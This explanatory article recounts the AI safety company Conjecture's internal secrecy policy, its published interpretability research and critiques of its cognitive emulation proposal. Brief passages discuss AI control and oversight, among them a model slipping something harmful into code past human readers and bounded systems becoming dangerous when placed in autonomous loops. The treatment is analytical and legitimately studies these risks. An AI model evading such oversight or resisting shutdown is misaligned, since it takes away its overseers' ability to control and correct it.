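Conjecture recognised that secrecy was hard on people, but first responded that they should embrace the difficulty. It wrote that the emotional toll was "well aligned with reality" and that attempts to soften it might make things worse. By default, the company would avoid employing people who had trouble keeping secrets. It then conceded that it did not have the time to be so selective, and that applicants could not reliably predict how they would cope. It therefore considered the remedies described earlier, such as adding a trusted friend to a project.

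Two staff members had also volunteered as confidants for anyone who preferred not to go to the founders. Conjecture did not exempt these conversations from the policy, so an employee could presumably talk about stress but not about the project causing it.

The secrecy rules also applied to partners at home. Conjecture told staff not to brag to romantic interests, reasoning that an employee who trusts a partner with a secret makes that choice for every colleague on the project. If 30 employees each have a 95% chance of keeping a secret, there is a 21% chance that it stays secret, and this falls to 5% if each of them tells one equally reliable partner. An employee who thought it essential to tell a partner could ask the team to add that person to the project formally.

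### One person with the whole picture

Conjecture listed reasons why organisations need to share information internally, including aiming research in the right direction, checking that people are doing useful things and avoiding duplicate projects. Under the policy, only Leahy could do these things across the whole company. The Lightcone commenter thought this would be bad for Leahy, because it is very difficult to make strategic decisions with nobody to consult. The commenter suggested that two people should know every secret.

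A second person would have increased the risk of a very large leak. In the earlier example of six silos, the chance of losing all six secrets was about 1 in 20 with one coordinator who is 95% reliable, and it is about 1 in 10 with two. Whether the added risk is worth taking depends on how much discussion improves a chief executive's decisions, which nobody can calculate. But Conjecture argued that talking to many people about one's work helps a great deal, and it is hard to see why this would apply to an engineer and not to the person choosing the company's direction.

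The anonymous critics who assessed Conjecture in June 2023 were more concerned about the policy's effect on staff. They argued that it concentrated power in the chief executive even more than is usual at a technology company. Employees might not know what large parts of the company's work involved, or even that they existed, and so could not challenge the strategy or tell whether their employer was adding to the risks from AI. The critics were unsure how serious this problem was because they did not know how much of the work was secret, and Conjecture has never published a figure. If only one or two small projects were secret, employees could see nearly everything and the objection would be much weaker.

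Beren describes how such an arrangement can go wrong. Leaders can justify a decision by citing hazardous information that they cannot share, so nobody can question it. Someone acting in bad faith can use secrecy to keep employees from comparing notes, or threaten to fire a whistleblower for breaking it. Access to secrets also becomes a mark of rank. People claim to have dangerous ideas too often, because the claim makes them look clever and responsible and nobody can show that an undisclosed idea is worthless.

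Conjecture had declared that access should bring no prestige, but Beren's experience suggests that declaring this is not enough. As Conjecture's head of research, Beren was senior enough to see how such a policy worked. However, Beren's essay does not name Conjecture and presents the complaints as patterns in the wider alignment community, so it is not direct evidence that Leahy or anyone else at the company abused the rules.

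### Who could revoke the policy

The nondisclosure agreements bound the staff, but the company was under no comparable obligation. The June 2023 critics pointed out that the policy had no legal force and that either Leahy, as chief executive, or a majority of the owners could overturn it. They considered the policy among the most restrictive at any AI company, and stricter than they would have recommended, but hesitated to rely on it if commercial pressure grew. They also noted that Leahy had changed his mind more than once about releasing language models.

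The critics proposed changing the company's charter. After some trigger, such as a high valuation or signs that AGI was close, voting control would pass to an independent board, while the investors and founders kept their financial stakes. One reader doubted that a new board would make the company more robust and complained that the critics had not argued for it. An independent board would have let someone other than the founders refuse a change of policy, though it could also have made bad decisions about secrecy.

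Conjecture published its rules as a safeguard, but outsiders had little means of holding the company to them. If it had released a secret result without the required votes, readers would have seen an ordinary research post, with no way to know that it came from a secret project or that somebody had objected.

A reader of the original post asked Conjecture to report after six months on how the policy was working, and added that it might have trouble doing so without leaking information. Four months later Conjecture reported that the policy bound all employees. It did not disclose how many projects had been secret, how many had changed level or whether anyone had broken the rules, though such totals would have revealed little.

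### Whether anyone else adopted it

In November 2022, Conjecture said that one other organisation, which it did not name, had privately adopted a similar policy. Orthogonal came closest to a public commitment in April 2023, but it cited Conjecture's policy as a precedent only for sharing information internally. For publication, it preferred unlisted posts, which anyone with the link can read. It did not announce disclosure levels, a coordinator or a voting procedure of its own.

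The critics thought the policy itself was fairly standard, and compared it to the way hedge funds and classified research projects divide up information. Conjecture published more of its procedure than Anthropic, which described its own formal review in a short statement without explaining who carried it out or whether one objection could block a paper.

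## The research Conjecture published in 2022 and what outsiders did with it

Conjecture published research despite its secrecy rules. In 2022 it released an essay on what kind of thing a language model is, a paper on how to divide a neural network into meaningful parts, and a short report on a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Outsiders could read, test and correct this work. The report was the roughest of the three and had the most influence on other researchers.

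### Language models as simulators

In September 2022, janus, a pseudonym shared by two Conjecture researchers, published the essay *Simulators*. AI safety writers had long sorted hypothetical AIs into agents that pursue goals on their own, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that GPT, meaning any language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, is none of these.

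Such a model takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next word. To generate text, a program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Janus called the model a *simulator* and the characters in its text *simulacra*, and compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to objects that move according to those laws. If a user starts a story about a smuggler, the model may produce a smuggler who plans bribes and border crossings. On this account, the goal belongs to the smuggler rather than to the model, which goes on predicting text after the scene changes and the smuggler disappears.

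Janus concluded that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's power. The essay also gave a reason to expect less danger from the model itself. During this kind of training, a model predicts text that already exists and is never exposed to the consequences of its output, so it isn't rewarded for making text easier to predict or for resisting shutdown.

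In January 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander explained the idea to general readers in *Janus' Simulators*, on Astral Codex Ten. Later that year Bereska and Gavves (2023) based a position paper, *Taming Simulators*, on it. They added that developers can still turn a simulator into an agent by training it further with rewards for output people like. They also proposed a "simulator hypothesis" that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the processes that produced the text.

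A LessWrong commenter had warned against something close to that hypothesis. The commenter agreed that generating text word by word is a simulation, in which the text so far is the state of the simulated world, but thought it would be a mistake to infer that the model contains a working copy of the people and events behind the text. The first claim is true almost by definition, which may be why janus later wrote that the essay mostly says obvious things. The second would need experimental support, and Bereska and Gavves did not run any experiments.

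Another reader thought the essay's core thesis was wrong because predicting text can be harder than writing it. If a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes, its author only had to multiply, but a model has to factor the product to predict the page correctly. A perfect predictor would need abilities that none of the authors it imitates had.

Publication also exposed a factual error. Janus had written that a system called the Decision Transformer reached state-of-the-art results after training on random behaviour. A researcher who had run those experiments replied that with random data the system reached only 4% of its performance with expert data.

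### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) asked which parts of a neural network a person should study to understand it. Many individual neurons are hard to interpret because they are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers therefore often study *directions*, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, instead of single neurons.

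Directions also have a problem, because multiplying all the activity in a layer by the same number leaves its direction unchanged but can change the network's output. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activity caused by a picture of a cougar, the network classified the animal as a cheetah.

This happens because neurons have thresholds. In the simplest case, a neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and then its output rises in a straight line. Each threshold cuts the space of possible inputs in two, so two neurons can divide it into four regions, and more neurons divide it further. These regions are the polytopes. Within one polytope no neuron switches on or off, so the network follows a single formula, which multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Neighbouring polytopes differ only in whether one neuron is on, and they usually have similar formulas.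 Black and colleagues proposed that a meaningful feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes.

They tested this in three ways:

- **Clusters.** If nearby activity shares a meaning, clusters of it should each have one. Most clusters in InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 did, including one for strings of DNA. But directions extracted by a standard method also mostly had a single meaning, which weakens the case for looking beyond directions.
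- **Boundaries.** A trained network should have more polytope boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. It did, and an untrained network did not, but the difference was small.
- **Scaling.** The network's answer should change where scaled activity crosses many boundaries. This was only partly true. The boundaries were densest when the researchers scaled activity down, yet the answer often changed when they scaled it up and crossed few boundaries.

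The theory is also hard to use because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues said they were not sure its benefits justified this difficulty.

### Conjecture's own verdict

Conjecture was harsher in its retrospective of 23 November 2022. It judged that its work on polytopes had negligible practical use because it had not enabled researchers to do anything new. *Simulators* had been popular and had probably sharpened people's intuitions, but experienced alignment researchers had not found it helpful. The company's philosophical work had mostly pointed at the hard problem without solving any of it. Refine, its incubator for independent researchers, had not produced the radically different research agendas it was meant to. Conjecture wrote that, overall, most of its efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

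Conjecture was judging itself by a very high standard. It was looking for results that would make people say "woah, that really works", and most alignment groups would have failed that test in 2022. In a reply, Ben Pace, who had met the team, wrote that he had put an 87% chance on the company being less competent at alignment than it turned out to be. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda broadly agreed with the company's self-criticism.

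Conjecture blamed some of its slow progress on polishing its work, which it did because it wanted to avoid embarrassing itself and to make its research easier for funders to follow. The effort for funders had taken a few months. Nanda strongly approved of its promise to publish faster and in rougher form, since he thought interpretability was full of small findings that would take a day's work and deserve a rough blog post. Alex Flint was more doubtful, writing that people who had made real progress on alignment had done so by staring at the problem for long periods. He asked how the company chose topics for two-week sprints.

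### The sparse autoencoder report

About three weeks later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. (Millidge is the Beren who later criticised infohazard norms.) They warned that the results were preliminary and said they were sharing them early so others could start using the method.

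They were working on *superposition*, a possible cause of polysemantic neurons in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Anthropic researchers had argued earlier in 2022 that a network can do this by giving each feature its own direction. The directions overlap, but the network can tolerate this because only a few features are active at a time.

*Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a 2023 guide to the report, gives the example of a model producing the word "prince". The model's internal activity might then be 2 × *royal* + 0.5 × *male* + 3 × *young*. A researcher sees only the sum and has to work out the components from many such sums.

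The guide also describes a game that shows why this is possible. One player secretly chooses three directions in three-dimensional space, and the other sees many points, each a mixture of only two of those directions. The points therefore lie on three planes, which meet along the secret directions. The solution depends on the mixtures being sparse, because points that mixed all three directions would fill the space between them.

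A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that looks for such directions automatically:

1. It takes in *x*, a list of *h* activity values recorded from the model under study.
2. An encoder turns *x* into *c*, a list of *J* coefficients, one for each candidate feature. None can be negative.
3. A decoder multiplies each candidate's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results. This gives *Dc*, a reconstruction of *x*.
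4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = (1/*h*) ‖*x* − *Dc*‖² + (*α*/*J*) Σ|*c*ⱼ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, weighted by *α*, penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. After training, the directions in *D* are the candidate features.

Sharkey and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They created 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and made each data point from about five of them. They scored the result by finding the learned direction closest to each true one and averaging the similarity over all 512, with 1 as a perfect score.

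The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely when *α* was between about 0.03 and 0.3. It still worked with up to eight times as many candidates as true features. This mildly surprised the researchers, who had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions.

The method was much less convincing on a real language model, a six-layer network with 31 million parameters. The true features were unknown, so the researchers compared autoencoders of different sizes to see whether they found the same directions. The similarity score never rose above about 0.4. Even the largest autoencoder used all of its 102,400 candidate features, which was a sign that the model might have more than 100,000 features. The researchers called this evidence very weak. If the model did have that many, applying the method to the largest models might cost more than training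 them.

### Corrections, replications and new papers

Readers soon found a problem with the penalty. A commenter noticed that larger autoencoders needed a larger *α* and suspected either a bug or a division by the number of candidates, *J*. The report's description had omitted that division and was corrected. The division itself also turned out to be a mistake, because doubling *J* halves the penalty on each coefficient even though the number of real features has not changed. Sharkey later credited Logan Smith, who worked on a follow-up paper, with identifying this mistake.

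Conjecture did not release its code with the report, partly to save time. In June 2023 *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the artificial-data experiment and published new code, because the original was proprietary. Its authors also knew of replications by Adam Shai and by Trenton Bricken of Anthropic. So even Conjecture's published research was only partly open, but the report described the experiment fully enough for others to rebuild it.

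Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) wrote the first full paper on language models to build on the report, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and cited the report as their starting point. Sharkey, who had left Conjecture by then, supervised the project. The team applied the method to two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, without dividing the penalty by the number of candidates.

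To measure whether a feature had a clear meaning, they showed GPT-4 examples of text that activated it and asked for a description. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. In early layers, features from the autoencoders scored far higher than single neurons or directions from older methods, but in the last layer they scored barely higher. Scores also varied widely between features. A feature for words beginning with "w" got 0.55, while one supposedly for actions got −0.11, which means its description failed to predict its activity.

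Cunningham and colleagues also checked that the features affected what the model did. One feature responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability that the next piece of text was "s", as in "let's". The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, published the work as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

Anthropic's paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, followed in October 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion data points from a one-layer language model, roughly 500 times as many as the 15 million or so Conjecture had used. With the extra data, the features became sharper and easier to interpret. This supports Sharkey's later suspicion that Conjecture had trained its autoencoders too little, though Cunningham's team got useful results in one experiment from only about 7 million data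 points.

Bricken and colleagues also tested an alternative that Conjecture had found increasingly attractive, building models without superposition. They concluded this would not work, because neurons can mix meanings even then. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that each call for a different next word. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

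### How much credit the report deserves

Anthropic's paper described its method as similar to Sharkey's but said that the earlier interim reports had investigated the approach independently. An Anthropic researcher had also commented under Conjecture's report that Anthropic was already working on something very similar. Anthropic would therefore probably have published its paper without Conjecture's work.

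After both papers had appeared, Sharkey, who had an interest in the answer, estimated that the report had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. Sharkey thought the two papers partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results", and that critics had treated the policy unfairly. Sharkey regretted giving the figure of 100,000 features, because many readers took it too seriously despite the warnings.

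Other groups soon adopted the method. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* described using it to steer GPT-2 XL, or change what the model writes by altering its internal activity. A single feature for anger worked better than an existing technique, but results for weddings were mixed. The interpretability company Goodfire listed Conjecture's report as the first reference in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* and called sparse autoencoders the most successful tools of their kind so far.

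The method became popular, but it remained unclear whether the features it finds are the ones a model uses. Sharkey suspected that they are often too fine-grained, and that the method finds directions that are easy to separate whether or not they matter to the model. The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. In a commenter's simple example, the true value is 2 and the loss for guessing *x* is (2 − *x*)² + *x*, which is lowest at *x* = 1.5.

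A more serious challenge came in January 2025 from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. It compared trained language models with models with random weights, and found that autoencoders scored about equally well on both. A random model has learned nothing, so a good score cannot by itself show that the autoencoder has found something the trained model learned. Tests that remove a feature and observe the effect, like the one with apostrophes, give stronger evidence.

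### The dispute over quality

The anonymous critics of June 2023 called most of Conjecture's public research low-quality. They suggested judging it by the standard of a workshop paper, which needs less novelty than a full conference paper, and thought that all of it combined would fall short. They said the hypotheses were unclear and the evidence seemed cherry-picked. They also wrote that much of the work consisted of isolated observations that nobody had built on or tested properly in other settings.

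Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" but agreed that its own research output had been weak. It believed it had polished its work too much, whereas the critics found many of its posts hard to understand and wanted internal peer review before publication.

The critics chose to assess *Simulators*, the polytope paper and the infohazard policy in detail because Conjecture's leaders had been excited about them in the third quarter of 2022. The sparse autoencoder report came out after that quarter, and the critics mentioned the work without assessing it, so its later influence does not rebut what they wrote about *Simulators* and the polytope paper. Conjecture had already conceded that both were of limited use.

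The report's history counts against the broader claim that Conjecture's work led nowhere. A major conference published a paper built directly on it, a higher standard than the critics had set. But that paper added tests on real models, comparisons with other methods and public code, so its acceptance is little evidence of the original report's quality. The critics had a point about rigour, since the report's penalty was wrong and its experiment on a real model was inconclusive. Internal review might have caught the error in the penalty, though a commenter noticed it without any formal process.

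The critics also accepted that a company can reasonably try many risky ideas, hoping that one succeeds. A single useful report could then justify a year of weak ones, but only if it made a large difference. Even Sharkey's most generous estimate of that difference was four months. The critics had little of this evidence when they published on 12 June 2023. The replication with public code had come out ten days earlier, and Anthropic's paper came out almost four months later.

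## What cognitive emulation proposed, part by part

Sparse autoencoders help researchers look inside networks that already exist. In February 2023, about ten weeks after its report on them, Conjecture proposed building AI that would need less of this analysis because its designers would understand most of its parts from the start. The proposal, *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), was a short post with 14 footnotes, which contain some of its most important qualifications. Conjecture took no credit for the ideas and saw its contribution as taking them seriously and combining them. It thanked unnamed external reviewers who had commented on the post before publication under the infohazard policy.

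Conjecture wanted to build a bounded system, meaning one whose builders can predict and limit its greatest abilities in advance. An aligned system, which would act in people's interests even when unsupervised, would be a much more ambitious goal. In *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Leahy illustrated the difference by saying that an aligned system asked to shoot you in the foot would refuse and bring you flowers, while a CoEm would take off your whole leg. Conjecture thought that bounding a system was far easier than aligning one, and hoped to use bounded systems to speed up alignment research.

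### The chess example

Conjecture wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Two chess programs show how demanding this standard is. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined enormous numbers of positions and scored them with rules that its programmers and chess advisers had written. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, started with only the rules of the game and played against itself until a neural network had learned to suggest promising moves and judge positions. The network then guided a much more selective search.

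| Player | Source of its strength | Can people follow its reasons? | Within human range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Very fast search and hand-written scoring rules | Mostly | No |
| AlphaZero | A trained network that guides a search | Only the search | No |
| Strong human | Trained intuition and a short search | Partly | Yes |
| CoEm (the goal) | Human-like reasoning from understood parts | Yes, with marked exceptions | Yes |

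Conjecture conceded in a footnote that it expected CoEm to be a slower path to AGI, and compared the approach to Deep Blue. Deep Blue took a lot of custom human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which is in some sense simpler. Deep Blue would not count as a CoEm either, because Conjecture wanted systems to be both understandable and human-like. Its engineers could explain why it chose a move, but it found that move by a search that no person could carry out.

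The way humans play chess is a bigger problem for the slogan. A commenter on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, who had a modest chess rating of about 1400, reported looking only a few moves ahead, no deeper than as a beginner, and had heard that grandmasters look no deeper either. The commenter attributed most of the skill to an opaque sense of which moves and positions are good, which players develop through puzzles and games and can't pass on in words. AlphaZero seemed to the commenter to play the same way. If that is right, a program that plays well for human reasons needs something like AlphaZero's network, and Conjecture hoped to use such networks as little as possible.

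Conjecture had already conceded part of this by counting much of human intuition as "Magic", its word for computation that works without anyone knowing how. Leahy answered more fully when Greenberg raised a similar point about scientists' hunches. He thought reproducing fast, intuitive thinking cleanly would take about 50 years of research, and he was content to let language models supply it. He wanted to emulate the slower process around the hunches, in which people write arguments down, check them and build on one another's results. This process has to pass through language, which carries very little information compared with what goes on in a brain, so Leahy inferred that it must be fairly simple.

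This works better for science than for chess. Scientists have to convince their colleagues, so they leave reasons that others can follow, while a chess player only has to win. Conjecture therefore took its slogan from chess, where reasoning that others can follow, the part of human thinking Leahy most wanted to copy, matters less than it does in science.

### Emulating reasoning rather than neurons

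Conjecture wanted to copy the functions of human thought, such as weighing two pieces of evidence, rather than simulate a brain. Either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out these functions, but the result had to match what a human mind would logically do, and the abstraction must not "leak".

An abstraction lets people rely on what a component does without knowing how it works, and it leaks when the hidden details affect the result anyway. For example, in most programming languages, 0.1 + 0.2 usually comes out as 0.30000000000000004 because of the way computers store fractions, so a check that the sum equals 0.3 fails. Conjecture wanted no unaccounted-for weirdness of this kind by default, and any exceptions to be explicit.

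This seems very hard to verify for a component that contains a neural network. Suppose a module judges whether a paragraph supports a claim, and it agrees with people on all 3,000 randomly chosen examples. Its builders can then be 95% confident that it disagrees in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar cases, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. But they have learned little about cases unlike the examples, where a leak is most likely to surprise them. Looking inside the module would help, but Conjecture's own interpretability work had shown how difficult that is.

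Conjecture also assumed that existing models do not already think as people do. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) described the logic of large language models as entirely different from human thinking. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada disputes this kind of claim in Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), citing evidence from the methods that cognitive scientists use to study people. If Sripada is right, Conjecture overstated the contrast, but its other complaint, that language models are black boxes, would still stand, because a process can be human-like without anyone being able to inspect it.

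### Tracking Magic

AI developers usually gain new abilities by putting more computing power into systems they do not understand. Conjecture wanted to reduce Magic instead. It accepted that many useful functions would need some, and proposed to track where each piece was and why it was there.

Its model was the programming language Rust. Before a Rust program runs, the compiler checks that it will not read or overwrite memory in dangerous ways. Some useful operations can't pass these checks, so programmers may put them in a block labeled "unsafe" and take responsibility for them. If a 20,000-line program later corrupts its memory, and only 100 lines are in unsafe blocks, an engineer can start by checking those 100 lines.

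The comparison with Rust's unsafe blocks is helpful but makes CoEm look better than it should. Rust's compiler checks the code outside those blocks, but no equivalent exists for checking that a step of reasoning is sound. The unsafe label also shows where the danger is without containing it, since one bad line in the block can corrupt memory anywhere in the program. Conjecture wrote of minimising how many times it used uninterpretable methods. By that count, a system with 200 hand-written modules and one call to GPT-4 has very little Magic, even if GPT-4 does nearly all the difficult work.

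Conjecture's post left open how to remove Magic from a system. One reader's best guess was that it would take a lot of mechanistic interpretability, explaining a language model one subsystem at a time until little mystery remained. The reader liked the idea but had studied only one such result in depth. That result gave a clear match only for single-layer linear models trained on a simple regression task, which are very different from real language models.

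The July introduction pointed to another route, in which Conjecture would build AI from components, use language models sparingly and train them for specific, predictable tasks. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, posted in April 2023, gives an example of how this might work. One language model, deliberately not trained on code, plans the work. When it needs software, it has to write a specification in English, and a person or a separate specialised model builds the program. People can read every request that passes between the two. This would make it harder for the planner to slip something harmful into a program unnoticed, though it would not explain what happens inside either model.

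Another commenter objected that CoEm looked like what people had tried before deep learning, and that AI had not worked until researchers switched to Magic. That history is discouraging, though the earlier researchers had no language models to fill in the parts they could not write by hand. CoEm's chances depended on how much useful work lay outside those parts, and on whether anybody could write the rest down.

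### Predicting and bounding abilities

Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error at predicting text will fall as they add data and computing power, but they can't tell from this which abilities the model will have. Conjecture pointed out that people had discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release. A developer could therefore move from a harmless system to a dangerous one without noticing. Conjecture hoped that people who understood their system deeply enough would know the limits of its abilities in advance.

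*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, which three readers posted in March 2023, challenges the assumption that understanding a system is enough to predict what it will be able to do. Neuroscientists who completely understood a two-year-old's brain could assess what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same brain could do at thirty. One of the three, Charlotte, argued that people and advanced AIs can both carry out any computation in principle, so what matters is whether they can do a task in a reasonable time with few enough errors. How quickly those errors decline with experience seems about as hard to predict for an understandable system as for any other.

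A builder could avoid some of this by freezing the system after testing so that it stops learning. Conjecture did not say whether CoEms would keep learning in use. Freezing would not fully solve the problem, because a frozen system can still do more when someone gives it a new tool or better instructions. People found many of GPT-3's abilities just by trying new prompts.

Leahy later illustrated the sort of understanding he had in mind with the example of a person who can't read code and asks GPT-4 for a program. That person has no guarantee of what is in it. GPT-4 will explain the program on request, but it has no access to its own computations, and if the user deletes the explanation and asks again, it may give a completely different one. A CoEm would return the program with a causal trace, a record of the steps that actually led to it. The user could pick any decision in the trace and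 see which fact or inference it rested on.

Such a trace would be valuable because users could reject a result whose reasoning they could not follow. But it arrives with the answer, so it would not tell them beforehand what else the system could do, as a bound on its capabilities must. The trace also protects only people who read it, and Leahy granted that checking a whole chain would usually be far too much work. If one step in a 50-step chain is bad and a user checks five at random, the chance of finding it is one in ten.

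### Staying in the human range

Conjecture wanted CoEms to be as safe as people, and for the same reasons. It argued that societies have long experience with how people behave and how to limit the harm they do, and have built their laws around human abilities. An AI that exceeds those abilities makes the laws unreliable. Conjecture did not think that people are inherently aligned, or that a human mind would stay safe through 100,000 years of improving itself.

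Conjecture derived a test from this. If CoEms replaced the people in any scheme, the scheme should work much as before. A system that failed the test would be "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

Speed makes the test hard to pass. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation*, from April 2023, asks whether an AI is still at a human level if it writes in seconds what takes a person hours. For example, a town planning office might have to answer every objection it receives, and a typical resident might spend an evening writing one. A CoEm that writes one a minute can send 1,440 a day. The office couldn't cope with that many, even though a person could have written any one of them.

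The same post gives a political example. A large protest against an autocrat usually has to grow from a small one, which the police can suppress while people are still organising. If CoEms could plan and coordinate much faster than people, authoritarian governments might become less stable. That could be good, but nobody designed those governments to depend on how long it takes to organise a protest, and other institutions probably also rely on human slowness in ways that nobody has noticed.

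Builders could slow the system down. Another commenter had heard a Conjecture employee describe CoEm as safe to run at human speed, and thought this made it nearly pointless, because anyone who wants one human-level mind at human speed can hire a person. A thousand such minds at a thousand times the speed would be a completely different system, with its own pressures that might make it dangerous. Between these extremes, twenty assistants at three times human speed would do the work of 60 people, which would be useful without being such a drastic change. Conjecture needed to show that some such middle point would speed up alignment research enough to matter while staying within what institutions can handle, but it did not say where that point might be.

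When Greenberg objected that even Deep Blue was superhuman at chess, Leahy agreed that "no smarter than a human" was probably the wrong description. He preferred to say that a CoEm solves problems the way humans do. It would still outperform people in practice, partly because it would not sleep or have emotional problems.

The top of the human range is also unknown. People were bad at arithmetic until they invented positional numerals, the system in which the 2 in 205 stands for two hundred, then became surprisingly good at it. The commenter who gave this example worried about persuasion in particular. One person can learn mental tricks that look like Magic to another, so a mind may be hard for people to contain even if it stays within the human range.

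Others doubted that people know how to build safe institutions even when their members are human, since AI companies were racing one another despite the danger. One reply was that food and medicine are much safer than in Victorian times. Conjecture needed to claim only that societies usually limit the harm people do. But it also argued that the problem was urgent because ordinary companies, staffed by people, were about to cause a catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that relies on what societies know about managing people.

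### Retargetability

Conjecture's last principle was that people are "corrigible-ish", meaning that others can correct and redirect them to some extent. For example, employers can pay workers to do many kinds of task, and speedrunners put massive effort into lowering an arbitrary number, the time they take to finish a video game. Conjecture expected this flexibility to come fairly naturally with human-like thinking. It thought emotions, values and desires were mostly separate from that thinking, and that designers could largely leave them out.

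*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asks whether redirection means changing a system's tasks or its goals. An employer can change what a worker does by offering a bonus, but the worker usually keeps the same goals and may stop when the money ends. Changing the goals themselves is much harder, and the three readers asked how anyone would do that to a neighbour who was just as clever and powerful. People are therefore a poor model for redirecting goals, and if Conjecture meant only tasks, the readers wondered why being redirectable was so important.

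Leahy's interview with Greenberg suggests that a CoEm would have no goals to change. He said it would work like an extension of the user's brain, with the user supplying the will to act, and insisted that it would be neither an agent nor a person.

That deals with the neighbour but conflicts with the previous principle. In a footnote, Conjecture listed emotional, cultural and self-preserving constraints among those that laws take for granted. Leahy also told Greenberg that people don't do terrible things in large part because they dislike doing them. A system without emotions lacks this restraint. A soldier ordered to fire on a peaceful crowd may refuse, but a CoEm with no will except its user's would obey. It fails the swap test because of the obedience that makes it easy to direct.

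### From understood parts to a bounded whole

Even if Conjecture had understood every component, it would still have had to show that the whole system was bounded, which does not generally follow from understanding the parts. A NAND gate, for example, is a simple circuit that outputs 0 when both of its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. With enough of these gates, an engineer can build the processor of any digital computer, including one that runs AlphaZero, but understanding the gate completely does not help predict how well the computer will play.

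Leahy's favourite example has the same difficulty. He argued that his own computer showed how far human-level reasoning can go. Thousands of people at Apple and its suppliers designed and built it, and they had to explain their work to one another, so no step was superhuman. This is good evidence that a long chain of reasoning can stay understandable. But no individual could have built the computer alone, so it is also evidence that ordinary steps can add up to something far beyond any one person's abilities. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that a CoEm could not invent a technology that the mathematician John von Neumann couldn't have invented. But a thousand von Neumanns working together for years could probably invent technologies that one could not.

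A thousand copies that each think ten times as fast as a person do 10,000 years of thinking in one year. Leahy described CoEm as a way to turn one person into 1,001, rather than making one mind a thousand times smarter. Earlier in the same interview, he said that a thousand sociopathic von Neumanns would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a third world war. On his account, a thousand copies would be useful rather than disastrous because they have no goals of their own and the person in charge has good sense, not because each copy stays within human limits.

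Leahy acknowledged that a user could easily break the bound. AutoGPT, a program that became popular in spring 2023, fed GPT-4's output back to it in a loop, so that the model could set itself tasks, search the web and act on what it found. If somebody put a CoEm in a loop like that and told it to build nanotechnology, Leahy said, "you die". According to *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, he also expected that making a CoEm superhumanly intelligent would be as straightforward as "changing variables". Conjecture makes a similar concession in its last footnote. The main text describes designs that "limit" systems, but the footnote changes this to designs that "allow the user to limit" them, so the bound depends on the user keeping to it.

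One commenter pointed out that a design with many components is not automatically interpretable, robust or easy to redirect. Somebody has to show that a particular arrangement of parts has these properties, and Conjecture had not published one.

Long chains of steps also have a more ordinary weakness, which is that small error rates add up. If a task takes 50 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To reach 95%, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time. A checker that catches nine out of ten errors and gets those steps redone would be enough, as long as it doesn't tend to miss the same errors the system tends to make, as a second copy of the same language model might well do.

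Failures like these make a system less useful without necessarily making it more dangerous, but they tempt its builders to abandon the design. If one large model can do the whole task in a single opaque step 90% of the time, the team with the 50-step version has a good reason to merge some steps, and each merger reintroduces Magic.

### How CoEm differed from similar proposals

Conjecture named several predecessors to cognitive emulation, including the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and the research nonprofit Ought. It considered the proposal less similar to the work of John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

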